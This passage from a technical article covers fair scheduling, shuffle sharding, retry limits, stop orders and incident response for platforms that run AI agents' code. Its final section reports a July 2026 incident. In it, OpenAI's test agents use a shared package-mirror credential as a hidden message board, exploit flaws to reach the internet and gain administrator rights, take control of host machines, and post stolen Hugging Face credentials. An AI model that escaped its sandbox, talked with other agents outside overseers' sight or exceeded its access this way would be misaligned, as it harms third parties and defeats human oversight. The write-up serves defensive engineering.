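| B | 22% | 33% | 5 | 13 GB |
| A | 44% | 33% | 4 | 9 GB |
| B | 44% | 67% | 1 | 8 GB |
| A | 67% | 67% | 0 | 4 GB |

A's three jobs use two thirds of the cluster's memory, and B's two jobs use two thirds of its processors. Each runs more jobs than it could with half the cluster to itself, where A could run only two and B only one.

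Equalising the sum of each tenant's shares of all resources can leave a tenant worse off than having its own machines. Ghodsi and colleagues give the example of a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, where each of one tenant's jobs needs 2 processors and 2 GB and each of the other's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. The first tenant gets only 43 per cent of each resource, less than the half it would get from an even split.

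Dominant resource fairness also gives tenants no reason to exaggerate their needs, because a larger request raises their dominant share and moves them back in the scheduling order. Badly designed rules can encourage exaggeration. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran empty loops to qualify.

The method treats the cluster as one pool, but a real platform has many hosts. The last 4 GB in the example might be spread over four machines, none with room for another of A's jobs. The operator must also decide whether to count the resources that sandboxes request or those they use. Counting actual use is fairer for processors, because most sandboxes need far less than they request, but counting requests is safer for memory, because a job may suddenly need all the memory it requested.

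### Amazon SQS fair queues

An operator can also buy fair queueing as a ready-made service. In July 2025, AWS announced it for its Simple Queue Service (SQS), which stores messages until a program is ready to process them (*Amazon SQS introduces fair queues for multi-tenant workloads*, 2025). On a code-execution platform, each message would be a job. The operator labels it with the tenant's identifier, and the workers need no changes.

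SQS changes the order of jobs only when one tenant becomes a *noisy neighbour*, a tenant whose load worsens service for others. It does not take every tenant in turn. According to AWS's *How Amazon SQS fair queues work*, a tenant counts as noisy if it has at least 30 jobs in progress and they make up more than 10 per cent of the total, or if it has recently used more than 10 per cent of the workers' processing time. The second test catches tenants with a few slow jobs. Both thresholds are approximate.

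Once SQS has identified a noisy tenant, it delivers other tenants' jobs first. The noisy tenant's jobs wait longer, but SQS doesn't drop them or limit their rate, and it delivers them as usual when no other tenant has jobs waiting. If several tenants are noisy, SQS first delivers jobs from the one with the fewest in progress. Five equally busy tenants would each exceed the 10 per cent threshold, so this rule would share the workers among them roughly equally. A tenant stops being noisy when its backlog is gone or when it has had no jobs in progress for five minutes.

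SQS treats each job without a tenant label as a separate tenant, so it would count 36,000 unlabelled jobs as 36,000 tenants with one job each. The control plane should therefore add the label itself after checking who sent the job, and should never accept a tenant's label unchecked.

SQS is a good choice for an operator who already uses AWS and whose tenants all have an equal claim to the workers. It cannot give more weight to customers who pay more, and it does not account for memory.

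### When long jobs already hold every worker

Suppose the platform is idle at noon, and a tenant submits 100 jobs that each take an hour. A fair scheduler gives that tenant all 100 workers, because no other tenant needs them. At one minute past, another tenant submits a ten-second job. It is first in line, but it waits 59 minutes. SQS would behave the same way, because it changes only the order in which jobs start and does not limit how many workers a tenant can hold.

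The wait is this long because all the jobs started together, as they often do in a training run. If they had started at regular intervals, a worker would become free every 36 seconds. An operator can't rely on jobs being spread out this way, so the platform needs a cap, a reserve or a way to interrupt jobs.

A cap of 90 jobs per tenant would have left ten workers free in this case, but two large tenants could still fill the platform together. The operator can instead keep a *reserve*, such as ten workers for tenants with fewer than five jobs running, which works however many large tenants there are.

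Interrupting long jobs avoids idle workers but is harder to do well. Evil Martians describes software that divides a long job into small steps, records the last one completed, and returns the job to the queue after a set time, such as two minutes. This suits jobs that the operator's own developers wrote, but a platform that runs unknown code has to pause the whole sandbox. Daytona's virtual machines release their processors and memory for other tenants to use when paused. But the program may lose its network connections, and saving a large amount of memory takes time. Restarting the job from the beginning later is simpler, but it wastes up to an hour of work and may repeat an action such as sending an email.

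With ten of the 100 workers held in reserve, the tenant with 36,000 ten-second jobs needs 67 minutes instead of 60. If each worker has two processors at $0.05 per processor-hour, ten idle workers cost $1 an hour. In return, a small tenant's job usually starts at once instead of waiting up to an hour.

A reserve of ten workers can finish one ten-second job a second. If small tenants' jobs arrive at random at half that capacity and vary in length, standard queueing formulas predict that about 4 per cent of them will have to wait. At nine tenths of capacity, two thirds will have to wait, for ten seconds on average. Above one job a second, the reserve develops a backlog. An operator should therefore size the reserve for the small tenants' busiest hour, but making it much larger than that would bring little benefit. At half capacity, adding ten more workers would double the cost to spare about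 4 per cent of jobs a short wait.

The platform can also lend reserved workers to any job with a time limit of 30 seconds, so that fewer stand idle and each one is back within that time. A reserve is hardest to justify when nobody is waiting for the results, as with overnight reports. It is easier to justify for training runs, because a run waiting for its last few test results can leave graphics processors idle, and those usually cost far more than ten spare workers.

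### When one customer has many accounts

The methods described so far share capacity between accounts, so a customer with a thousand free accounts gets a thousand shares. A paying customer competing with those accounts on the platform with 100 workers would get one turn in 1,001, or about one ten-second job every 100 seconds.

Limits on each account fail in the same way when one user opens many accounts. Vercel's free plan allows ten sandboxes at once, so a thousand free accounts could run 10,000, as many as a paying team. SQS wouldn't identify a noisy neighbour either. With 100 workers, most of the thousand accounts would have no job in progress and the rest would have one or two, well below both thresholds. Dominant resource fairness gives users no reason to exaggerate a job's needs, but they can still get a larger share by opening a second account.

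The remedy is to divide capacity first between groups of accounts, then between the accounts in each group. The operator can use trust levels as the groups. For example, if all free accounts together get a tenth of the capacity when a 100-worker platform is busy, they share ten workers, enough to run one ten-second job per second. Paying customers keep the other 90 workers, however many free accounts anyone opens.

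This does not yet help honest free users. If 50 of them share the workers with the thousand accounts, each can run one job every 17 or 18 minutes. If the operator links the thousand accounts by their behaviour and gives them a single share, each honest user can run a job every 51 seconds. If the operator links honest users by mistake, their jobs slow down, but they keep their accounts.

Free accounts also need a firm cap on the total number of workers they can use together, even when other workers are idle. A fair scheduler gives unused workers to any tenant with jobs waiting, and a cryptocurrency miner always has more to run. The mining would not delay other tenants, but the operator would pay for the electricity or the rented machines.

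On an internal training cluster, each training run counts as an account, so a team that starts ten runs gets ten shares unless the scheduler groups runs by team. On a rented service, one customer may have a million users of its own, and equal shares per account would give that customer the same share as a hobbyist. Its share should instead reflect what it pays. The platform can then divide that share among the customer's users if the customer labels each job with the user who submitted it.

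### The measure to watch

The average wait across all jobs doesn't show whether sharing works. In the example where one tenant has 36,000 jobs and another has one, the average is about half an hour whether the jobs run in a single first-come queue or the tenants take turns. Taking turns cuts the single job's wait from an hour to at most ten seconds, but one job in 36,001 hardly affects the average.

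During one tenant's surge, the operator should watch the *dwell time* of quiet tenants' jobs, which is the time from a job's arrival in the queue until a worker starts it. According to AWS's *Building resilient multi-tenant systems with Amazon SQS fair queues*, SQS reports the number of jobs waiting, the age of the oldest job and other figures, both for the whole queue and for quiet tenants alone. During a surge, the figures for the whole queue should rise while those for quiet tenants stay low. If both rise, either the platform has too few workers or the sharing has failed.

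These figures can look better than the service that tenants receive. If the platform rejects a job three times before accepting it, the operator should measure dwell time from the first attempt, because a strict rate limit would otherwise make the queue look short. Dwell time also leaves out the time a job spends running, so the operator should record that separately. Otherwise, a job that starts at once but runs slowly on a crowded host will look like good service.

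The figures for quiet tenants also depend on the platform correctly identifying the noisy ones. If an attacker used a thousand accounts, SQS would count the attacker's backlog as that of quiet tenants. The operator would see that there was a problem, but not which tenants it affected. A separate figure for long-standing paying customers would show whether the attack was affecting them.

An operator can test how workers are shared before a real surge. One test tenant submits 36,000 ten-second jobs while another submits one every minute. If tenants take turns correctly, each of the second tenant's jobs should finish within about 20 seconds of arriving. The operator should then repeat the test with hour-long jobs, and again with the 36,000 jobs spread over a thousand free accounts.

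## Splitting queues and services to limit how far a failure spreads

Fair queueing, which serves tenants in turn, protects a tenant with few jobs from another tenant's backlog, but not from a job that crashes its host. Suppose each host runs 40 sandboxes, and one tenant submits a job that crashes the kernel, as an agent's file search once did at DeepSeek. All 40 sandboxes on that host stop. The queue never receives a result, so it gives the job to a second host, which also crashes, and then to a third. Fair queueing doesn't prevent this, because the tenant has submitted only one job. Limiting each customer's request rate doesn't help against such a "poison request" either, according to AWS's *Shuffle Sharding*.

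A tenant can also harm everyone on a queue by filling its storage. A million jobs that each carry a one-megabyte script take up a terabyte, and once the storage is full, the platform cannot accept jobs from anyone. In some queues, one tenant's backlog can block other tenants long before the storage is full. Amazon's SQS first-in, first-out queues keep the jobs in each group in order, and an operator might make each tenant a group. SQS looks for available groups only among the first 120,000 messages, according to AWS's *Avoid large message backlogs with the same message group ID*. If those messages all belong to one tenant, jobs that other tenants submit later must wait until the backlog shrinks.

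To contain such failures, the operator can divide the platform so that each tenant's jobs reach only part of it.

### Fixed shards and cells

A *shard* is a group of workers or queues that serves only some of the tenants. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives the example of a service with eight workers. In a single pool, a tenant whose requests crash workers can bring down all eight. Dividing the workers into four shards of two limits the damage to that tenant's shard, which serves a quarter of the tenants.

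Splitting a pool of workers into shards requires the operator to keep more spare capacity. When one worker in a pool of eight fails for an ordinary reason, the other seven share its work, but in a shard of two, the remaining worker has to do twice as much.

Fixed shards can also carry very uneven loads. GitHub (2026) reports that on 9 July 2026, one shard became overloaded in a data service that prepares the machines for customers' automated jobs. This shard handled the busiest type of machine. For most of the incident, which lasted more than nine hours, about 8 per cent of runs started more than five minutes late and 2 per cent didn't start at all. The overload also affected some of GitHub's AI coding agents, because their jobs run on the same system. An operator who divides work by type should expect the most popular type to overload its shard first.

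A *cell* is a complete copy of the platform, with its own queues, workers and databases, that serves a fixed group of tenants. According to AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?*, cells share no data. A simple router uses the tenant identifier in each request to send it to the right cell. With ten equal cells, a failure in one leaves 90 per cent of requests unaffected. Unlike a shard of workers, a cell also keeps faults in its queue or database from spreading to other tenants. The operator can install new software in one cell first, so a bad update harms only that cell's tenants. Cells don't necessarily require more machines, because the operator can divide its existing hosts among them.

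Each cell has a maximum size. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* recommends measuring that limit and adding capacity with new cells instead of larger ones. A training run that requests 32,000 sandboxes at once, like the largest on DeepSeek's platform, may not fit in an ordinary cell. It would then need its own cell or have to be split across several.

Cells are independent only if nothing changes them all at once. On 8 July 2026, an automated process at GitHub changed a setting on virtual machines in several separate environments for business customers. A safeguard that normally prevents such changes didn't apply to this one. In the worst hour, most requests failed for about 84 per cent of the active tenants in those environments. The operator should therefore roll out changes to settings one cell at a time, as it would new software.

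### The mathematics of shuffle sharding

*Shuffle sharding* gives each tenant its own randomly chosen subset of workers. These subsets can overlap, so there can be many more subsets than workers. For example, eight workers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs.

Suppose tenant A's jobs crash both of its workers, leaving six healthy. Another tenant is equally likely to have any of the 28 possible pairs, so it has a 15/28 chance of having two healthy workers, a 12/28 chance of sharing one crashed worker with A, and a 1/28 chance of sharing both.

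The table compares the three arrangements when one tenant crashes every worker it can reach.

| Eight workers | Other tenants who lose all their workers | Other tenants who lose one of two | Other tenants who share any worker with the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 100% | – | 100% |
| Four fixed shards or cells | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Shuffle sharding, two workers each | 3.6% | 43% | 46% |

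The last column matters if a job breaks out of its sandbox instead of crashing the host. An intruder needs only one shared host to reach another tenant's files. Shuffle sharding is therefore much better than fixed shards at containing degradation, but worse at containing compromise. An operator can combine the two by putting sensitive tenants in separate cells and shuffle sharding the workers within each cell. According to AWS's *FAQ* on the subject, a subset should never extend across cells, because the cells would no longer be independent.

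With *n* workers and *k* for each tenant, the number of possible subsets is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!).

The probability that two tenants share exactly *j* workers is

C(k, j) × C(n − k, k − j) / C(n, k).

The first term counts the ways to choose *j* of the first tenant's workers, and the second counts the ways to choose the rest from the other workers.

Amazon developed shuffle sharding for Route 53, its service for looking up the numerical addresses of websites. Attackers often try to make a site unreachable by flooding such services with requests. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which gives about 730 billion possible combinations. If Amazon chose the four servers at random, then out of a million other domains, about 7,800 would share one server with a domain under attack, 17 would share two, and probably none would share three. Amazon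 also checks the assignments so that no two domains share more than two servers. An attack on one domain therefore leaves every other domain at least two working servers.

AWS's older post gives different figures for the example with eight workers, with 1/56 of customers affected when each customer has two workers and 1/1680 when each has four. The correct figures are 1/28 and 1/70. The post counts workers 3 and 5 as a different subset from workers 5 and 3, although the order makes no difference to a tenant. The author later corrected the same mistake in an example about playing cards, but not in the figures for workers.

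Giving each tenant more workers makes tenants more likely to overlap. If each tenant gets four of eight workers, two tenants have a 1 in 70 chance of sharing all four, but a 69 in 70 chance of sharing at least one. Several heavy tenants can then easily cover every worker on the platform. Kubernetes uses shuffle sharding to queue the requests that reach its control server. Its *API Priority and Fairness* gives the chance that heavy users fill every queue assigned to a light user.

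| Queues | Queues per user | 4 heavy users | 16 heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 | 11% | 99% |
| 64 | 8 | 0.05% | 36% |
| 128 | 8 | 0.0003% | 2.7% |
| 512 | 6 | Under 0.000001% | 0.002% |

With only one heavy user, the chance is below one in 200 million in every row. How many heavy users an operator expects at once is therefore a better guide to the number of queues than the odds for a single pair.

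A freejacker can run many heavy accounts at once. Suppose a platform has 100 workers and assigns each account two at random. A freejacker with 100 accounts would reach about 87 of the workers, and a tenant with light use would have about a 75 per cent chance of sharing both of its workers with those accounts. Linked accounts should therefore share a single pair of workers, just as they share a single turn in the queue.

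### Using the remaining worker

If a tenant's jobs keep going to a crashed worker, the tenant's healthy workers can't run them. On Route 53, the computer looking up an address tries another server when one fails to respond. On a code-execution platform, the placement service has to retry jobs on the tenant's other workers. AWS recommends testing these retries carefully.

A crashed host is easier to handle than a slow one. Suppose a tenant has two workers, one healthy and one that is slow and shared with other tenants. If the placement service waits 30 seconds before trying another worker, half the tenant's jobs could start 30 seconds late. The platform should record the failure, send later jobs to the healthy worker, and check the slow one occasionally.

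The healthy workers also need spare capacity for the extra jobs. In the example with eight workers, if two crash and every tenant that still has a healthy worker moves its jobs to that worker, the load on each of the remaining six rises by about 29 per cent. They can absorb this only if they are normally less than about 78 per cent busy.

Retrying elsewhere works only if a tenant's workers can fail separately. Two workers on the same host crash together, so the operator should assign hosts rather than slots on them. AWS's open-source software for assigning shards can also spread each tenant's subset of hosts over several data centres. Services that store data are harder to divide this way, because another server can take over only if it has a copy of the tenant's files.

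### AWS Lambda's queues

Amazon's Lambda service uses shuffle sharding for queues of jobs whose callers don't wait for the result. *Handling billions of invocations*, by Aleksandrov and Pandey, explains why simpler designs fell short. Spreading jobs at random over many queues handles more traffic than a single queue can, but it puts a heavy tenant's jobs in all of them. Assigning each tenant to one queue, as stochastic fair queueing does, still leaves a few tenants waiting behind the heavy tenant's jobs.

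Lambda therefore gives each tenant several queues and puts each new job in the shortest of them. Suppose the tenant from the earlier example has queues 12 and 57 and submits 36,000 jobs, so each queue receives about 18,000. Another tenant with queues 57 and 80 still gets quick service, because its new jobs go to queue 80. With 100 queues and two per tenant, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so only about one tenant in 5,000 has the same pair as the heavy tenant. With three queues per tenant, there are 161,700 combinations.

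This method works only if the number of waiting jobs is a fair measure of the wait. Ten one-hour jobs would look like a shorter queue than 50 one-second jobs. A platform that runs unknown code could instead compare the total of the jobs' time limits, or check how long the oldest job has been waiting.

Lambda also monitors the queues for sudden surges and automatically moves a heavy tenant's traffic to a dedicated queue. Aleksandrov and Pandey note that such surges are often legitimate, as during holiday shopping, so the dedicated queue is meant to improve that tenant's service as well as protect the others. Some other Amazon systems keep a shared spillover queue, according to the Amazon Builders' Library. When a worker takes a job from a tenant who has exceeded a set rate, it moves the job to the spillover queue, where it runs when capacity is available. Moving a job takes little work compared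 with running it, so workers can sort even an existing backlog this way.

A tenant whose jobs crash hosts needs separate hosts as well as a dedicated queue. With only a dedicated queue, the jobs still run on workers that other tenants use, so a crash affects those tenants too.

### Separate queues by risk and purpose

Random assignment treats all tenants alike, but the operator usually knows something about them. Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs, assigns each program a trust level and keeps less trusted programs apart from more trusted ones. A program from a free account never runs in the same process as one from a large business customer, according to Cloudflare's *Security model*. Cloudflare also moves suspicious programs away from valuable ones. It gives a program its own process while the developer is using the debugging tools, because security researchers have examined those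 tools less closely.

On a code-execution platform, the same approach could lead to four groups of queues and workers.

| Queue | Jobs | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Suspect jobs and jobs that may have crashed a host | Separate hosts with no egress, never shared with other queues |
| Free | Jobs from free and trial accounts | A fixed number, even when others are idle |
| Interactive | Paid jobs with a person waiting for the answer | Enough for the busiest hour, with idle workers lent to short jobs |
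| Training and overnight | Large batches that can wait a little | The rest, plus any that the interactive queue can lend |

The quarantine queue needs enough workers to handle false alarms. The detector in the earlier example flagged 10,940 of a million daily jobs, and more than nine in ten of those were false alarms. If each flagged job ran for ten minutes, together they would keep about 76 workers busy on average. An operator with only ten quarantine workers would effectively block honest customers. Tenants in the quarantine queue should also take turns, and the operator needs a deadline for reviewing each job and returning honest tenants to the normal queues.

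Each extra queue makes it more likely that some workers sit idle while jobs wait elsewhere. Kubernetes handles this by letting quiet groups of requests lend capacity to busy ones, within limits the administrator sets for each group.

Google Cloud engineers Donthineni and Abdulsalam (2026), in *Solving the "Noisy Neighbor"*, propose a similar division for data-processing systems. A small router sends each customer's data to one of several separate pipelines. The most important customers get dedicated pipelines, and small customers share. The engineers say one failure can affect under 5 per cent of the platform, compared with 100 per cent for a single pipeline. But they give no measurements, and the figure can hold only if every pipeline carries less than 5 per cent of the work.

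Abuse by some members of a low-trust group harms the other people in it. GitHub serves visitors who haven't signed in from a separate pool of servers. When abnormal traffic hit that pool in June 2026, requests from other signed-out visitors waited so long that they failed, according to GitHub (2026). Honest users of a free tier face the same risk, so the operator still needs to limit each account in that tier.

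### Jobs that repeatedly crash workers

A platform has to distinguish program failures from worker failures. If a script ends with an error, the job has finished, so the platform should return the error to the model rather than rerun the script. If the worker disappears without reporting anything, the platform can reasonably try again, because the host may have had a faulty disk.

The platform should limit how many times it tries to run a job, then move the job to a *dead-letter queue*, which stores jobs it has stopped trying to run. SQS can do this automatically after a set number of failures, according to AWS's *Capturing problematic messages in Amazon SQS*. Amazon's own teams set an alarm for any job that arrives in this queue, because it usually means there is a bug, and they can rerun the job after fixing it. On a code-execution platform, the job may instead be an attack, so someone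 should examine it on a quarantine host before returning it to the normal workers.

When a host with 40 sandboxes crashes, the platform may not know which job was responsible. It can restart the 40 jobs on 40 different hosts. If one of those hosts also crashes, only one job was on both, and the platform should run that job in quarantine if it tries it again. By then, the job has stopped two hosts and 80 sandboxes. A training run may contain hundreds of copies of the same harmful command, so the platform should also count crashes per tenant and pause the run after a few.

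Replacing crashed workers too quickly can undo the benefit of shuffle sharding. Grafana's *Isolate tenant workflows using shuffle sharding* describes this problem in Loki, a program for storing and searching logs. In its example, each tenant has four of 50 workers, so two tenants have a 71 per cent chance of sharing none and only a 0.0004 per cent chance of sharing all four. But if Loki immediately replaces each worker that crashes, a tenant who repeats a harmful search can crash one worker after another throughout the pool. Grafana suggests waiting about a minute before assigning a replacement. Even with that delay, the tenant could crash four more workers every minute, so the platform also needs the limit on crashes.

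A queue can start a second copy of a job that is still running. If a worker doesn't finish a job within a set time, SQS makes the job available to other workers. With a five-minute limit, a 20-minute job will have four copies running by the fifteenth minute. Overload slows jobs down, so more of them exceed the limit, and the service can "essentially fork-bomb itself", as the Amazon Builders' Library puts it. The worker should regularly extend the limit while the job is running, and stop the job if it can no longer do so.

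### How retries multiply load

Creating a sandbox often requires a chain of service calls. Suppose an agent calls a software library, which calls the platform's interface, which calls the scheduler, which calls the host, which requests files from a storage system. If the storage system fails and each of the five callers makes three attempts, the storage system receives 3⁵ = 243 requests for one sandbox. A training run that starts 1,000 sandboxes would send it 243,000 requests. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* does the same calculation for a database and concludes that a system under this load is unlikely to recover.

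AWS generally lets only one service in such a chain retry. It also limits retries with a token bucket, which slows them to a fixed rate when failures are common. Callers that double their delay after each failure should add a random amount, because otherwise a thousand agents that failed at the same time will retry at the same time. The platform should give every request an identifier that stays the same when the caller retries. It can then recognise the retry and avoid starting a second sandbox, as Amazon's training cluster did when callers gave up and tried again.

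Retries prolonged a major failure at GitHub on 6 August 2026. A routine software update briefly reduced capacity in one data centre, the remaining servers became overloaded, and errors spread to other clusters. As the main services recovered, a bug gave workers jobs that GitHub had already cancelled. The workers kept retrying these jobs instead of taking valid ones, which created a "self-amplifying backlog", according to GitHub (2026). GitHub had to limit incoming work while it added capacity. A worker therefore needs a clear reply when a job no longer exists, and must then drop the job.

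Restoring service too quickly can cause another failure. On 25 July, GitHub had trouble with a data store that tracks which worker has which job, and about a quarter of runs failed. GitHub then returned traffic to a region where engineers were still adding capacity. Several servers there failed, the healthy ones reached their connection limits, and 60 per cent of runs failed at the peak. GitHub now requires a period of stable operation before it restores traffic. Lambda increases traffic gradually after a failure and prevents any one customer from taking too much of the recovering capacity.

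### Shared services

Running jobs on separate workers doesn't contain a failure if all the jobs depend on the same package mirror. OpenAI reports that heavy traffic from agents made such a mirror unavailable at the company in July 2026, and that many jobs used the same credential to reach it. When every job uses the same credential, the service can't set separate limits by credential, and revoking the credential cuts off every job.

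Each tenant, and preferably each job, should have its own credential for each service. The service can then count, slow or block one tenant's requests without affecting other tenants. The proxy can add this identity to requests outside the sandbox, where the job cannot change it. Cloudflare's proxy labels every outgoing request with the program that sent it, so staff can trace and block abuse.

A limit on the number of requests isn't always enough, because some take far more work than others. Listing every file in a large cache might take as much work as thousands of ordinary downloads. Kubernetes estimates how many items a listing will return and counts a large listing as several requests.

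Databases often run out of connections first. Donthineni and Abdulsalam recommend allowing each worker only one or two. If a database accepts 500 connections, 200 workers with two each would use 400, but with ten each they would need 2,000. A tenant with 150 workers could still hold 300 of the 500, so the database also needs a limit for each tenant. Log stores and caches need separate storage quotas for the same reason.

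### Orders to stop a job

The control plane is also a shared service, and it has to work when everything else is overloaded. If orders to stop jobs share a queue with requests to start them, a stop order could wait behind 36,000 new requests while the job it is meant to stop may be causing the overload.

Kubernetes divides its control server's capacity into separate shares, including one each for health updates from machines, its own scheduling software and requests from jobs. This way, a job that floods the server can't prevent the platform's own software from working. Requests from the main administrators' group are exempt from these limits. An operator can also exempt stop orders, but must make sure that no job can obtain the permissions that grant the exemption.

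Kubernetes doesn't apply these protections to some long-running requests, including remote commands and live log viewing. A platform that uses Kubernetes' remote commands to run each step of an agent's work therefore needs its own limit on those commands. A stop order also still has to wait if it depends on another request that has ordinary priority, such as one to find out which host is running the job. Every service that a stop order uses therefore needs reserved capacity.

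OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that halts the output of models used in its research within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and keeps working when other systems fail. If the stopping system itself fails, the models' output stops. This is a sensible default for research on powerful models, but on a commercial platform it would turn a fault in the stopping system into an outage for every customer. A milder version would let each host run for a few minutes without contact with the stopping system, then block egress and refuse new jobs. With either design, halting the model doesn't necessarily end a program the model has already started, so the platform must also be able to stop the sandbox.

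### Overloading one tenant on purpose

An operator can check these divisions with four test tenants on a separate copy of the platform. Tenant A causes the trouble, and the operator assigns workers so that B shares none with A, C shares one and D shares both. B, C and D each submit a ten-second job every few seconds while A runs the following tests.

| What A does | Result if the division works |
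|---|---|
| Submits 36,000 jobs | B's and C's jobs still start promptly |
| Submits jobs with very large files | The platform rejects A's jobs at A's storage limit and accepts everyone else's |
| Repeatedly crashes its workers | B is unaffected, C's jobs move to its healthy worker, and A's job goes to the dead-letter queue |
| Sends far too many requests to the package mirror | The mirror slows or blocks A, and the others' downloads take their usual time |
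| Starts a large batch while the storage system is switched off | The number of requests stays within the retry limit |

D may well lose service when A crashes its workers, because A and D share the same subset of workers. If B slows down in any of the tests, B still shares something with A, perhaps a database or a login service.

During each test, the operator should order A's jobs to stop and measure the time until the last process ends. The operator should also record how long B's, C's and D's jobs wait before their first attempt, separately from retries. Amazon uses this measure in its service for internet-connected devices, where it gives early warning of a system-wide problem. The number of workers each tenant uses is also worth recording. If A's jobs run on more workers than its subset contains, the platform is replacing crashed workers too quickly or ignoring the assignment.

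The limits themselves can cause an outage if they cover too many tenants. On 5 August 2026, GitHub applied a protective rate limit more broadly than intended and delayed every new job for its cloud coding agent for 52 minutes, according to GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026). To catch such a mistake, the operator should set A's limit close to zero and confirm that the other three tenants' jobs still run. The operator should then keep testing until A's backlog has cleared, because the surge of work during recovery may overload a service that withstood the original failure.

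## Responding to an alert, and what the July 2026 intrusion showed

When a detector flags a job, the operator can do anything from slowing the job down to closing the customer's account. Stronger responses need better evidence, because they do more harm to an honest customer and some can't be reversed.

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the alert is false | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
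| Slow the job down | One weak sign, such as hours of steady load | Results arrive late | Yes, at once |
| Quarantine the job or tenant | One strong sign or two weak ones | Jobs wait for scarce workers and may lack network access | Yes, although a moved job may have to start again |
| Cut the network | One good sign of theft or of contact with a forbidden system | Downloads and uploads fail halfway | Mostly, but the job has to reconnect |
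| Pause the job and keep evidence | A serious action that nobody can yet explain | The job is late, and investigators hold a copy of the customer's data | Yes, if the program survives the pause |
| End the job | A confirmed breach, or continuing harm to others | The customer loses unsaved work | No, the customer can only run it again |
| Revoke credentials | A sign that someone may have copied them | Every program that uses them stops working | No, the owner has to install new ones |
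| Suspend the account | Two independent kinds of evidence and a person's review | All the customer's jobs stop, and perhaps a product that depends on them | Yes, but not the business lost in the meantime |

An operator doesn't have to work down this list in order. Suspected theft, for example, calls for cutting the network at once.

A simple calculation helps to decide how sure the operator should be. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is right, *F* the harm that the response does to an honest customer, and *H* the extra harm it prevents compared with a milder response. The response is worthwhile if

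p > F / (F + H).

Suppose a job seems to be copying passwords. Pausing it would cost an honest customer about $5 in lost time, and letting a thief continue would cost someone $5,000. The operator should pause the job if the chance of theft is above 0.1 per cent. Once the job has stopped, suspending the whole account might prevent another $500 of harm but cost an honest business $20,000, so the operator should be about 98 per cent sure of theft before suspending it. With these costs, a flag from the detector in the earlier example, whose flags were right 8.7 per cent of the time, would justify pausing the job but not suspending the account.

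### Stopping a job without destroying the evidence

Ending a suspicious job erases everything in the sandbox's memory, including the unpacked program and any keys it has collected. It is better to block egress and pause the sandbox at the same moment, copy its memory and disk, and then end the job. If the network goes down a minute before the pause, a hostile program may detect the loss and delete its files.

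The operator should also save the proxy's log, the host's measurements and the model's tool calls before the platform deletes them on its normal schedule. The same tenant may be running hundreds of copies of the job, so the operator should then search the other sandboxes for the same program, destination or credential.

After a theft, the operator has to revoke every credential the job could have read, whether or not the job used it. Some systems hold a *signing key*, which they use to create login tokens for their users. An intruder who has copied that key can create new tokens indefinitely, so the operator must replace the key too.

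### Appeals and notices

An operator that suspends an account should tell the customer which rule was involved, which job broke it and when. The appeal form has to work without logging in, and someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal. A business whose product has stopped working needs an answer within hours. Until the appeal is over, the operator should keep the customer's files and let the customer download them, unless the files are stolen or malicious.

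Appeals also help the operator estimate how often it suspends accounts wrongly. If it suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 customers appeal and 40 of them win, at least 4 per cent of the suspensions were wrong. The true figure may be far higher, because many honest users of a free service will leave rather than appeal.

The operator should warn the owner of another system as soon as there is a plausible sign that a job has reached it, without waiting for the investigation to finish. The notice should give times, network addresses, affected account names and a person to call, but not the stolen passwords. The operator should separately warn people whose credentials the job used and the developers of any software whose previously unknown flaws it exploited. These warnings usually don't need to name the tenant.

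### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran as an internal package mirror.

#### From a missing file to a message board

The trouble began two months earlier, according to OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. This made the task impossible, so the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it.

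Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting anything because OpenAI had given them a shared Artifactory credential that let them write files as well as download packages. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this information never reached the people who led the response in July.

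#### The alert on 27 June and the outage on 4 July

On 26 June, agents used another flaw to gain administrator rights in Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool reported a *port sweep*, a series of attempts to find which services on a network respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. They also found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

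The detector worked and the responders found the right source, but they made the mistake of letting the run continue. Two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say why the responders didn't stop the run. They may have considered the traffic normal, because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce traffic that looks like hacking. A pause would have delayed the test by some hours.

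The agents kept using Artifactory heavily, and late on 4 July it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that agents had created and add-ons that could run commands. OpenAI took the mirror offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the mirror, blocked the route to administrator rights and removed the shared credential from new jobs. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

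At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. The rebuild had wiped the old message board, but Artifactory still accepted some requests without a login. An agent created directories with messages in their names, and others joined in.

The responders had fixed the flaws they knew about, but this didn't restore the separation. Before restarting jobs after such an incident, an operator should test the separation itself by checking whether a sandbox can reach an outside server by any route and whether two sandboxes can pass a random string to each other. The second check would probably have failed on 7 July if the testers had tried writing to Artifactory without a login.

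#### The intrusion

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls then stopped one of the agents from reaching the internet directly, but the agent reached it through Artifactory. The next day, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

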